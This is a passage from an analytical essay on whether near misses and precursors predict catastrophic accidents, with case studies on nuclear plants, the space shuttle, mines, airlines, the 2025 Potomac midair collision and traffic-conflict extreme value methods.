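Under this law, losses ten times as large are only about five times as rare. In the plant models, frequency falls much faster as losses grow. Losses above a billion dollars have occurred about 100 times as often as the models predict. The comparison is imperfect because the database includes fuel plants and other facilities as well as power reactors, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

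Sornette and colleagues suggest that the models leave out cascades, in which each failure makes the next one possible and more costly. If every stage of an accident has a one in five chance of leading to another that is ten times as costly, then a loss ten times as large is five times as rare at every scale, which matches the pattern in the data. The models also mostly treat a plant as a single isolated unit, but at Fukushima one flood disabled several reactors.

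The same data can be used to check whether q stayed constant as safety improved. After Chernobyl the rate of incidents fell by about 70%, but the relative frequency of large and small losses did not detectably change. If this is right, precursors and catastrophes declined by roughly the same proportion. But Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found a change in the distribution of losses using a larger database of 174 events. Among events costing more than $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the largest losses became more extreme relative to the rest. They suggest that better safety measures may have reduced small events more than large ones, although fuller reporting of small events could also explain part of the change.

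In April 2015 they also forecast a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. None has happened in the eleven and a half years since. By their figures, the chance of going that long without one was about 45%, so this is only slight evidence against the forecast.

### Seals and cold weather

The space shuttle failed often enough to test such estimates more sharply. Each joint between the segments of its two booster rockets had two rubber O-rings to hold in the hot gas. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* explains that the second ring was a backup in case the first did not seal. On the earlier flights with seal damage, gas had eroded a first ring or blown past it. In January 1986 Challenger launched at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight, and a joint failed.

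Two years later, the National Research Council's Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit worked out what an analyst could have calculated beforehand. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* divided the path to disaster into four steps and estimated each from the 23 earlier flights for which the committee had data.

| Link | Evidence from earlier flights | Probability at 31°F |
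|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the primary ring | Regression on temperature | 0.95 |
| Gas also blows past it | 7 of 24 eroded rings | 0.29 |
| Gas erodes the secondary ring | 2 of 7 such cases | 0.29 |
| The eroded secondary ring fails | No failures | Unknown |

The first link uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a probability so that it stays between 0 and 1. If p is the chance of erosion in one joint and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted curve is

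ln(p/(1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t.

At 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, the curve gives p = 0.33, or about two of the six joints eroding, and two did erode. At 31°F it gives p = 0.95, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to nearly 1 because 31°F is well below the temperatures in the data.

The last probability, that an eroded secondary ring fails, is difficult to estimate because such a failure had never happened. The first three multiply to 0.079 per joint, which must then be multiplied by the last. The committee left the last probability as an unknown and listed engineering evidence that might inform it, such as concern that the joint flexed at ignition and opened faster than the ring could follow. If the chance was one in ten, at least one of the six joints would fail on about 5% of launches at 31°F. If it was one in two, that would happen on about 21% of launches.

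Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a full statistical analysis in 1989. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more, and estimated that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. A value of 0.3 for the unknown link reproduces both figures. The flight data support the contrast between the two temperatures well, but the 13% depends on a link that had no recorded failures.

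Seven of the 138 joints on earlier flights had eroded, or about 5%. An analyst who ignored temperature and used that average for the first link, with 0.3 for the last, would have estimated the chance of disaster at about 0.8% per flight, 17 times lower than the estimate for 31°F.

Engineers and managers discussed the cold in a three-hour teleconference the night before the launch. The temperature effect was easy to miss because people looked only at the seven flights with damaged rings, among which temperature and damage seem only loosely related. But all four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones.

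Dalal and colleagues knew which part had failed and which variable to examine, an advantage nobody had before the accident. The shuttle had many other critical parts, and an analyst who tested each one against temperature, pressure and age would have found some alarming trends by chance. The analysis shows that the data contained a warning, but not how many false warnings such a search would have raised.

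### What the shuttle's risk models missed

Early estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000 per flight. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the most pessimistic early estimate was the closest. NASA made little use of such calculations before Challenger. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) attribute this partly to early analyses that gave very pessimistic odds of a successful mission.

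Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA used its most detailed risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents, and ended almost ten times lower than it began. It also rose at times. Benjamin and colleagues report an increase of about 80% when a ban on Freon changed how NASA applied insulating foam to the external fuel tank, and more foam began to break off during launch.

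They also used Hamlin's results to estimate how much of the early risk a good model could have captured at the time. The reconstructed risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. They replaced the risks from booster failure and launch debris with the much lower values that NASA's model gave near the end of the programme, to approximate what analysts would have believed if neither accident had happened. This reduced the total to 1 in 42. By the eve of Challenger, the true risk was about five times what a detailed model would have predicted.

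The reconstruction may exaggerate the early danger. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the shuttle would have had only about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did. At 1 in 42, the chance would have been 56%. Analysts may assign too high a probability to a cause they know has killed people, but they may also omit causes that never led to an accident.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck came close to anticipating the second accident in a 1990 study of the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat during re-entry. They combined records of debris damage and loose tiles with estimates of how damage would spread and which systems lay underneath. About 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk. They recommended that NASA check the bonding of those tiles and reinforce the insulation on the tank and boosters, because pieces of insulation could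 break off at launch and hit the tiles.

In 2003, foam from the fuel tank destroyed the shuttle Columbia, but it struck the front edge of the wing, which had carbon panels instead of tiles. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had identified the right source of danger, and better insulation on the tank would have reduced the risk to both the tiles and the panels. But their estimate covered only damage to the tiles, so it left out the kind of damage that killed Columbia's crew.

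### Adding an allowance for unknown causes

If models regularly miss a large share of the risk, analysts could multiply their results by some factor to compensate. Benjamin and colleagues looked for a suitable factor in the history of launch vehicles. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, developed in great haste, the initial risk was about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. For Delta, the two were about equal, because Delta was based on Thor, an older rocket that had failed in five of its ten first-year launches and had already revealed most of the faults.

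They propose an allowance that depends on how a system was developed, expressed as a multiple of the known risk:

- Nothing extra after about 125 flights or similar operations, if the risk has clearly levelled off.
- About one times the known risk for a new system with familiar technology, little time pressure and managers who put safety first.
- About four times for a new technology developed under significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety.
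- Up to nine times when the time pressure is extreme and safety clearly comes second.

For example, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a system in the third group would become 1 in 2,000. The allowance can shrink as the system is used. In the launch data, the total risk halved about every 40 flights while unknown causes made up most of it, because operators fixed each cause once it appeared.

Using the multiples is better than ignoring unknown causes, but they come from a small number of programmes, mostly in space flight. Analysts also chose them after seeing the accidents. The factor of five for the shuttle and the factor of four for reactors helped to set the multiples, so they cannot also be evidence that the multiples work. A fair test would apply the multiples to new systems and then count how often those systems failed.

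Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, give the allowance a formal structure. They treat known and unknown causes as independent, so that

total risk = known + unknown − known × unknown.

The analyst takes the known risk from the model and estimates the total risk separately, from experience with similar systems. For example, no launch vehicle has done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a claim of 1 in 500 for a new one would be hard to believe. The risk from unknown causes is then (total − known)/(1 − known). In the worked example, the model gives a 10% chance of failure and experience suggests about 30%, which leaves roughly 22% for unknown causes. The method also uses a completeness factor, the share of the total risk that the analyst thinks the model has found, to reconcile the two figures.

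This method requires the analyst to state an assumption about unknown causes. Ordinary risk models leave them out, which implicitly assumes that there are none. But the result depends mostly on the analyst's belief about the total. If experience had suggested a total of 15% instead of 30%, the unknown part would have been about 6%. Everett and Dezfuli argue that an analyst with no such belief has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This seems wrong for a new kind of system, where having no experience of similar systems is a reason to suspect that the model is incomplete.

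NASA has also used precursors to look for the missing causes directly. In *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, Maggio, Groen and colleagues describe trial sessions in 2007 and 2008 in which engineers reviewed anomalies from shuttle flights. They asked what physical process had caused each anomaly and whether the same process could do more damage elsewhere in the vehicle or under other conditions. A fault that seemed harmless in one system could therefore alert them to a risk in another.

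The sessions also produced a rule that participants should not cite past flights as evidence that something will not happen. The rule discards some information, because each harmless precursor lowers the estimate of q in the Bayesian calculation. It is still a reasonable precaution when the next flight may differ from earlier ones in a way that matters, as Challenger's did. In the first session, the group examined one failure in detail and found that analysts had excluded it from the shuttle's risk model as too improbable. The group recommended that NASA reconsider adding it.

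## Do more minor accidents and near misses go with more fatal ones?

Reactors and shuttles have had too few accidents to show whether places with more precursors also have more catastrophes. Mines and factories have had many more deaths, so researchers can look for a link in the records without a risk model. They usually start with a ratio that Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published in 1931. He estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause no injury.

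Heinrich based the ratio on about 50,000 incidents, according to *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018). The original data are no longer available, so nobody can check how he sorted the incidents. Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have concluded that the layers stay in roughly fixed proportion, and that the same causes produce all three layers, so preventing minor accidents will prevent major ones too. According to Tamuz, the old engineering assumption that only chance separates a near accident from an accident goes back to Heinrich.

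The ratio alone supports neither conclusion. Suppose a factory has 330 accidents of two kinds. Of the trips on the stairs, 290 cause no injury, 28 cause a minor injury and none causes a major one. Of the falls from ladders, ten cause no injury, one causes a minor injury and one causes a major one. Together they give the ratio 300:29:1. If the factory repairs the stairs and nobody trips again, the number of accidents drops by 96% but the number of major injuries stays the same.

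Pooling several sites can mislead in the same way. If one factory has 250 harmless accidents and no major injury, and another has 50 harmless accidents and one major injury, the pooled ratio is still 300 to 1, even though the factory with fewer harmless accidents had the major injury. A better test is to compare many sites and see whether those with more minor accidents also have more deaths.

### Mines and other workplaces

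Yorio and Moore did this with US mines, which by law must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as an unplanned roof fall. They used records from 27,446 mines that operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012, and asked whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. Their published averages imply about 180,000 mine-years, so about one mine-year in 270 included a death.

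For each fatal mine-year there were about 2 permanently disabling injuries, 149 injuries that led to lost or restricted working days, 71 milder injuries and 33 events without injury, so the totals do not form a triangle. There were fewer near misses than injuries because mines have to report only some kinds of near miss. A ratio like Heinrich's therefore depends partly on reporting rules.

The table shows how much one more incident of each type multiplied the odds of a death at the same mine in the following year.

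| Incident | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Milder reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of incident predicts deaths when considered alone, but much of this is because large mines have more accidents of every kind. In the model behind the right-hand column, doubling the hours worked raises the odds of a fatal year by about 70%. In the year before a fatal year, mines averaged ten times as many lost-day injuries as other mines, but only about twice as many per hour worked.

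Once the model adjusts for hours worked, neither of the two most common types of injury detectably predicts deaths. Disabling injuries and events without injury still do, though the effects are modest. One more disabling injury would raise a typical mine's chance of a death in a given year from about 0.37% to 0.5%, and one more event without injury would raise it to about 0.38%.

Yorio and Moore suggest a reason why events that hurt nobody predict deaths when most injuries do not. About three quarters of the events without injury were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or working face, which could easily have killed anyone underneath. A strained back can keep a miner off work for weeks, but the accident that caused it was probably never close to killing anyone.

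This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The 95% interval for events without injury is 1.01 to 1.03, and for lost-day injuries it is 0.99 to 1.02, so the two effects could be the same size. The model adjusts for hours but not for the type of mine. Nearly half the sites were sand and gravel operations, which rarely have a roof that could fall. Some of the association may therefore exist only because underground mines are more dangerous than gravel pits.

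The result also depends on how researchers group the injuries. Yorio and Moore found a more orderly pattern when they grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted. After allowing for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days had 2.7 times the odds of a fatal year compared with mines that had none. Mines with 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and those with 16 or fewer showed no detectable difference. But Yorio and Moore tried several groupings before choosing these, which made them more likely to find a neat pattern by chance.

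Yorio and Moore also calculate that about 83 events without injury would have the same effect as one disabling injury. This seems to come from dividing 6.63 by 0.08, but odds ratios multiply, so an event that raises the odds by 8% has to happen about 25 times to raise them by a factor of 6.63. With the adjusted figures, the number is about 16. Yorio and Moore conclude that no fixed ratio exists.

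They conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths, by an unknown proportion. Their study does not establish this, because it did not test any effort to reduce minor incidents. The results are still useful to an inspector deciding which mine to visit next. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also finds that less severe incidents can predict deaths the following year, but it uses the same mine records, so it is not independent confirmation.

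*Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (2018) tested the fixed proportions more directly, following more than 50,000 Chilean companies for 28 months to see whether the proportions between types of accident changed as the accident rate fell. They changed by a statistically significant but very small amount, and the study concludes that the pyramid is valid for practical purposes. That reading is reasonable, because with so many companies even a trivial change can be statistically significant. The study also recommends minor accidents as a signal of a firm's overall safety performance. But most accidents are minor, so a measure can forecast the overall accident rate well and still forecast deaths poorly.

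Researchers have also compared the causes of accidents of different severity, with mixed results. In Yorio and Moore's review, a 1998 study by Saloniemi and Oksanen supports the view that severe and minor accidents have different causes, and a study of medication errors by Taxis and colleagues found no fixed ratio between errors and harm. The safety writer Fred Manuele argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without warning in the record of minor incidents. The railway studies described earlier, however, found mostly the same causes behind near misses and accidents.

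Part of this disagreement may come from how broadly people define a cause. Poor training could cause both a cut finger and a roof fall, but an unsupported roof can explain only the roof fall. Studies that use broad categories, as the British railway study did, are more likely to find shared causes. But whether a repair prevents both kinds of accident depends on whether they share a more specific cause.

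### What voluntary reports can and cannot show

Much of the evidence about near misses in aviation comes from the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. An analyst cannot read its counts as rates, because they depend on how willing people are to report, as the tenfold rise in reports in the 1980s showed.

Pilots have reasons to report that are unrelated to danger. Filing a report gives some protection to a pilot who may have broken a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, will not suspend the pilot's licence, though it can still take other action. Tamuz found that some reports are terse notes, apparently filed only for this protection, while others describe a danger in detail and mention no violation. If the FAA enforced its altitude rules more strictly, pilots would probably report more altitude errors even if they made no more of them.

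The system also removes the names of airlines, which encourages competitors to take part but prevents anyone from comparing their rates. Its analysts sometimes call a reporter back for more detail but do not investigate independently.

The reports are much more useful for revealing dangers that nobody had recognised than for estimating rates. In the Boeing 757 cases described earlier, pilots nearly lost control behind the aircraft even though they had kept the distance that was supposed to protect them from its wake. A few credible reports from skilled pilots were enough to cast doubt on the distance rule. To estimate how often such an encounter would end in a crash, however, an analyst would also need to know how many other pilots had met the same turbulence and not reported it.

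### Did airlines with more incidents have more deaths?

Airlines also have to report accidents and some incidents, which gives more comparable counts than voluntary reports. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), by Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, compared these counts with passenger deaths. For each major US airline from January 1990 to March 1996, Barnett and Wang calculated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. They counted each crash as the fraction of its passengers killed (1 if all died, 0.2 if a fifth did), added up these fractions, and divided by the number of flights.

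They then correlated this death risk with each airline's rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a lower death risk. Removing trivial events, which might have hidden a positive link, made the correlation more negative. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 domestic flights doubled, while the death risk fell by a factor of three. An analyst who assumed that the ratio of deaths to incidents stayed constant over that period would have estimated a death risk six times the actual one.

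Barnett and Wang conclude that non-fatal events do not help to measure an airline's current safety. They offer little explanation for the negative sign, except to say that it is an oversimplification to think that only chance decides whether an event becomes fatal. One possible explanation is that some airlines report incidents more thoroughly and are also safer, like the thorough chemical plant in an earlier example. Another is that airlines that have more incidents learn more from them.

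Chance is probably the best explanation, because fatal accidents were so rare. With ten airlines, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be statistically significant, and none of these comes close. Suppose one airline is twice as dangerous as another, averaging two fatal accidents a decade instead of one. The safer airline will still have at least as many fatal accidents as the other in a given decade about 39% of the time.

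Barnett and Wang's own data show the same thing. From 1987 to 1996, USAir's death risk was five times that of the other large established airlines combined. Even if all these airlines had been equally safe, there would have been an 11% chance that one of them had as large a share of the losses as USAir did. In the previous decade, USAir's death risk had been about one-fifth of theirs. If an airline's death rate cannot predict its rate in the next decade, it is a poor standard for judging whether incidents are predictive.

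It is also possible that the airlines were about equally safe. In that case, the earlier thinning result implies that the numbers of fatal and non-fatal events at each airline would be independent, even if every fatal accident began as an ordinary incident. We would then expect a correlation near zero. The comparison can detect a link between incidents and deaths only if the airlines differ in how dangerous they are, and Barnett and Wang found no significant evidence that the large ones did. Their result is a good reason not to rank airlines by their incidents, but weak evidence that incidents and fatal accidents are unrelated.

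### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport near Washington. The collision happened over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died, making it the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents.

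The helicopter was flying along Route 4, which follows the river's east bank past the airport. The jet's approach to Runway 33 crossed that route. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, calculates that a helicopter over the bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. Further from the bank, the gap was even smaller. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, according to later testimony by the NTSB (2026).

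Three pilots from the Army battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying below the published heights would keep them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the routes to do that. The main protection was pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The jet also had a collision-avoidance system, which warned its crew of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. But the system does not give instructions to climb or descend below 900 feet on approach, because it would give too many false alarms.

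After the accident, analysts counted how often helicopters and airliners had passed close to each other near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 15,214 passes with less than one nautical mile between them horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Airliners and other commercial aircraft made 944,179 takeoffs and landings there in the same period, so there was one of the wider passes for every 62 and one of the very close ones for every 11,000. (The final report gives the very close passes as 0.004% of operations, but its own counts make it 0.009%.)

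When the NTSB's chair announced the figure of 15,214 in March 2025, FlightGlobal quoted her as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final report says it came from radar. The source matters because voluntary reports captured only a tiny fraction of these passes. The table shows how many events each source recorded near the airport in an average year, although the sources cover different periods.

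| Source | Events per year |
|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, helicopter close calls | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports of the same | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of the same | 8 |
| Pilots' reports through their airlines | 18 |
| Collision-avoidance commands to airliners, caused by helicopters | 20 |
| Radar, within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | 67 |
| Radar, within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | 790 |
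| Radar, within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 4,700 |

The Army's near-miss system contained no reports from the area. The precursor rate therefore ranges from zero to 4,700 a year, depending on the source. In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) noted that close encounters had no standard definition and that early and later counts had conflicted.

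Not every radar pass was a near miss. Often the pilots could probably see each other and were keeping apart deliberately, which radar cannot show. But a pilot who never saw the helicopter may not have known there was anything to report. In April 2024, an airline crew got a warning of something about 300 feet below them, and the captain could only guess that it was a helicopter.

### What the close passes implied about the risk

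One collision in 15,214 passes gives an escalation probability, q, of about 1 in 15,000. If only the 85 very close passes count as precursors, q is about 1 in 85. Both figures imply the same collision rate, roughly one every three years, because the number of precursors cancels, as before. Both are very uncertain because they rest on a single collision. The 95% interval for q runs from about 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 2,700 for the wider passes, and from 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 15 for the very close ones.

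Before the accident, the same record would have contained no collisions. By the rule of three, q was then below 1 in 5,000 for the wider passes, so the collision rate could have been as high as about 0.9 a year. Thirty years of similar traffic without a collision would have lowered that bound to 0.1 a year, about a third of the rate of one every three years that the accident seems to support.

That estimate is probably too high, since people are calculating it for this airport only because a collision happened there. Suppose 100 airports have equally dangerous helicopter traffic, and each averages one collision every 325 years. Together they average one every three and a quarter years, which is how long the radar count lasted. An analyst who looks only at the airport that had the collision, and divides one collision by three and a quarter years, will get a rate 100 times too high. To avoid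 this, the analyst would have to include the close passes at all the other airports, which had no collision.

It also would not have been obvious in advance which airport to study. One way to compare airports was by how often collision-avoidance systems told pilots to climb or descend. Near Reagan National this happened 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the systems do not give these commands to aircraft descending below 900 feet, so the count could not include conflicts like the one that led to the collision.

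The final report describes what each organisation knew before the crash but mentions no numerical estimate of the collision risk. The FAA's data-sharing programme had identified some risk from collision-avoidance commands near bridges further up and down the river. The airline, the pilots' union and the controllers' union had not identified an unusual risk of collisions with helicopters at the airport. The FAA had the radar data but did not routinely add them up. CBS News reported that the agency completed its studies of helicopter heights and close encounters in the months after the crash.

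The nearest thing to a calculation was an automated FAA tool that scored encounters by how close the aircraft were and how fast they were converging. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the tool sent 874 encounters near the airport for human review, and the reviewers classed none as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers had focused largely on whether anyone had broken the rules. The FAA's own definition of a near midair collision includes incidents in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, and radar showed passes that close more than five times a month.

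Some people had recognised the danger without a calculation. According to Good Morning America, an airline captain reported coming within 200 feet of a military helicopter in 2013, and wrote that what would be alarming elsewhere "has become commonplace" at this airport. After a near miss that year in the area where the 2025 collision happened, controllers formed a working group. The group proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 next to the airport, but the FAA did not do so. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

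The radar data allowed a rough estimate of the collision rate without using the collision itself. From 2018 to early 2025, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 1,000 feet of airliners an average of 65.6 times a month, and within 500 feet 5.6 times a month. Halving the distance made encounters about 12 times rarer. Three more halvings give about 60 feet, the distance at which two aircraft of this size would roughly touch. If each of those halvings also makes encounters 12 times rarer, there would be one collision about every 24 years. But if pilots who are already that close can no longer avoid each other, each halving might make encounters only four times rarer, because halving a circle's radius cuts its area to a quarter. There would then be about one collision a year.

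The higher figure would have been hard to reconcile with many years of safe operation. But even the lower figure, one collision in 24 years, is about one in seven million takeoffs and landings at this airport. That is close to the risk of death per flight from all causes that Barnett and Wang calculated for the large established US airlines between 1987 and 1996. Someone who had done this calculation in 2024 would have had good reason to move the helicopters, even without knowing which figure was closer to the truth.

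## Can the severity of near-collisions be extrapolated to crashes?

The rough calculation for the helicopters near Washington assumed that passes keep getting rarer at the same rate as they get closer, down to the distance at which two aircraft touch. Traffic engineers use a more formal version of this method on roads. They measure how close each encounter came to a crash, fit a curve to the most dangerous encounters, and use it to estimate how often crashes would happen. The method needs no event tree or crash records, but it works only if crashes lie on the same curve as near-collisions.

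### Measuring how close an encounter came

The most common measure of a near-collision's severity is time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speeds. For a car following another, it is the gap between them divided by the difference in their speeds. If the gap is 20 metres and the car behind is 10 metres per second faster, the TTC is two seconds. The analyst records the lowest value in each encounter, and a value of zero is a crash.

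When two vehicles' paths cross, engineers often instead use post-encroachment time, which is the time between the first vehicle leaving the crossing point and the second reaching it. They call encounters with low values on such scales traffic conflicts.

Road safety researchers use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the tails of distributions, to extrapolate from near-collisions to crashes. Hydrologists use it to estimate the sea level that will be exceeded once a century from a much shorter record. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that the theory assumes the process is smooth enough for its behaviour at observed levels to continue at unobserved ones.

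One result of the theory is that, for most distributions, the part beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold has approximately the same form, called the generalised Pareto distribution. Suppose the threshold is a TTC of u seconds, and let y be the number of seconds by which an encounter falls below it. The chance that an encounter beyond the threshold falls below it by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

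The scale, σ, sets how far below the threshold encounters typically go. The shape, ξ, sets how quickly the tail thins out. The formula is usually written for negated TTC, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash is the point where negated TTC rises to zero. An encounter reaches that point when y = u, so the escalation probability is

q = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

When ξ is zero, this becomes exp(−u/σ). When ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper limit, and if that limit comes before contact, q is zero. The crash rate is q times the number of encounters beyond the threshold per unit of exposure. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies this method to conflicts generated by a traffic simulator.

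### How much depends on the shape

Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds and the scale is 0.4. The table shows what would happen, on average, to 100 encounters beyond the threshold for four values of the shape.

| Shape, ξ | Fall below 1.0 s | Fall below 0.5 s | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 8 | 2.4 |
| −0.1 | 26 | 6 | 0.9 |
| −0.2 | 24 | 3 | 0.1 |
| −0.3 | 21 | 1 | 0 |

The number of encounters with a TTC below one second falls by about a sixth between the first row and the third, while the number of crashes falls by a factor of 24. A crash is impossible in the last row because the distribution's lowest possible TTC is 0.17 seconds. If the scale parameter were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the last row would give about one crash in 2,000 encounters instead of none.

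Near-collision data alone may not be enough to tell which of these rows is correct. With 100 encounters beyond the threshold, the standard error of the estimated shape is between 0.07 and 0.1, about the difference between one row and the next. Telling −0.1 from −0.2 reliably would take about 600 encounters. The absence of crashes isn't conclusive either, since 100 encounters would produce no crashes about 40% of the time if the shape were −0.1, and 9% of the time if it were zero.

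A threshold of two or three seconds would provide more encounters to fit, but the additional ones would be closer to ordinary driving, where the generalised Pareto formula may not hold.

### Intersections in Indiana

In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the method on right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. They filmed 16 intersections in Indiana for eight hours each and measured post-encroachment times frame by frame, as described in their full report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*. They took the shortest times in each 15-minute block, fitted an extreme value distribution to them, and calculated the chance of a crash per block. They then scaled this up to all the daytime hours in four years, about 2,200 times as long as the recording, and compared the result with four years of crash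 records.

The simplest version predicted no crashes at 12 of the 16 sites and 842 at another. Songchitruksa and Tarko then dropped four sites with few short times, removed some of the short times that came from queues, and let the risk vary with traffic and the number of conflicts in each block. The table lists the results for the remaining 12 sites in order of fitted shape.

| Fitted shape | Crashes predicted in four years | Crashes recorded |
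|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 36 | 18 |
| −0.05 | 10 | 7 |
| −0.11 | 387 | 7 |
| −0.17 | 1.4 | 3 |
| −0.23 | 0.4 | 1 |
| −0.27 | 6.5 | 6 |
| −0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.45 | 0 | 7 |
| −0.46 | 0 | 4 |
| −0.83 | 0 | 3 |

At seven of the 12 sites, the prediction fell within the 95% range for the true crash rate, as estimated from recorded crashes. Some of the predictions are impressive given that they were based on eight hours of film and no crash data. But the model predicted zero crashes at each of the six sites with a shape parameter below −0.3, and those sites had 16 crashes in total.

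Songchitruksa and Tarko report a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and recorded crashes after excluding the site with 387 predicted crashes. The correlation is only about 0.22 with that site included, and about 0.64 if both that site and the one with 18 recorded crashes are excluded. They also changed the model after seeing that its first estimates were implausible, so this was an easier test than a forecast would have been.

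The site with 387 predicted crashes had long queues that backed up into the intersection. Cars creeping through a queue can pass within a second of each other with little danger, while a one-second gap behind a driver who has run a red light is a narrow escape. The model assigned both the same severity. At the site with seven crashes and none predicted, it rained during the afternoon rush hour, and drivers left longer gaps than usual.

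Eight hours of film also left the estimates very uncertain. For the site with 18 recorded crashes, the model's 95% interval ran from zero to 850. In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash records. But more film would reduce only the random error, and the model would still fail to distinguish a queue from a red-light runner.

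The results of a test on a Michigan road were similarly hard to interpret. *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, a 2013 talk by Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud, describes how researchers recorded 117 drives along 2.3 miles of highway and measured how close each car came to leaving the road. The tail fitted to these measurements predicted 12 departures a year, but there were only 1.8 recorded crashes a year in which a car left the road. The prediction may be nearly seven times too high, or most drivers who leave the road may steer back without hitting anything.

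### Near-crashes and crashes in the same cars

A comparison is cleaner if the same instruments record both near-collisions and crashes. In the 100-Car study, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars in the Washington area with cameras, radar and other sensors and recorded about a year of ordinary driving. They found 69 crashes with complete data, many of them minor, and 761 near-crashes. They defined a near-crash as an event in which someone had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash.

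Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, asked whether near-crashes could stand in for crashes. In some ways they could, since each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher crash rate, and no contributing factor appeared only in crashes. But the ratio of crashes to near-crashes changed with traffic density, road curvature and surface condition, so q was not constant.

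The clearest difference was in what the drivers did. They reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the difference was larger still:

| | Driver reacted | Driver did not react |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crashes | 377 | 0 |
| Crashes | 5 | 9 |

About 1% of the 382 drivers who reacted crashed, compared with all nine who did not react. This is partly by definition, since an event could hardly count as a near-crash if nobody braked or swerved. The near misses that most resemble those nine crashes are therefore probably absent from the data. An example would be a driver who looked down at a phone and missed the car in front by luck, without either driver noticing.

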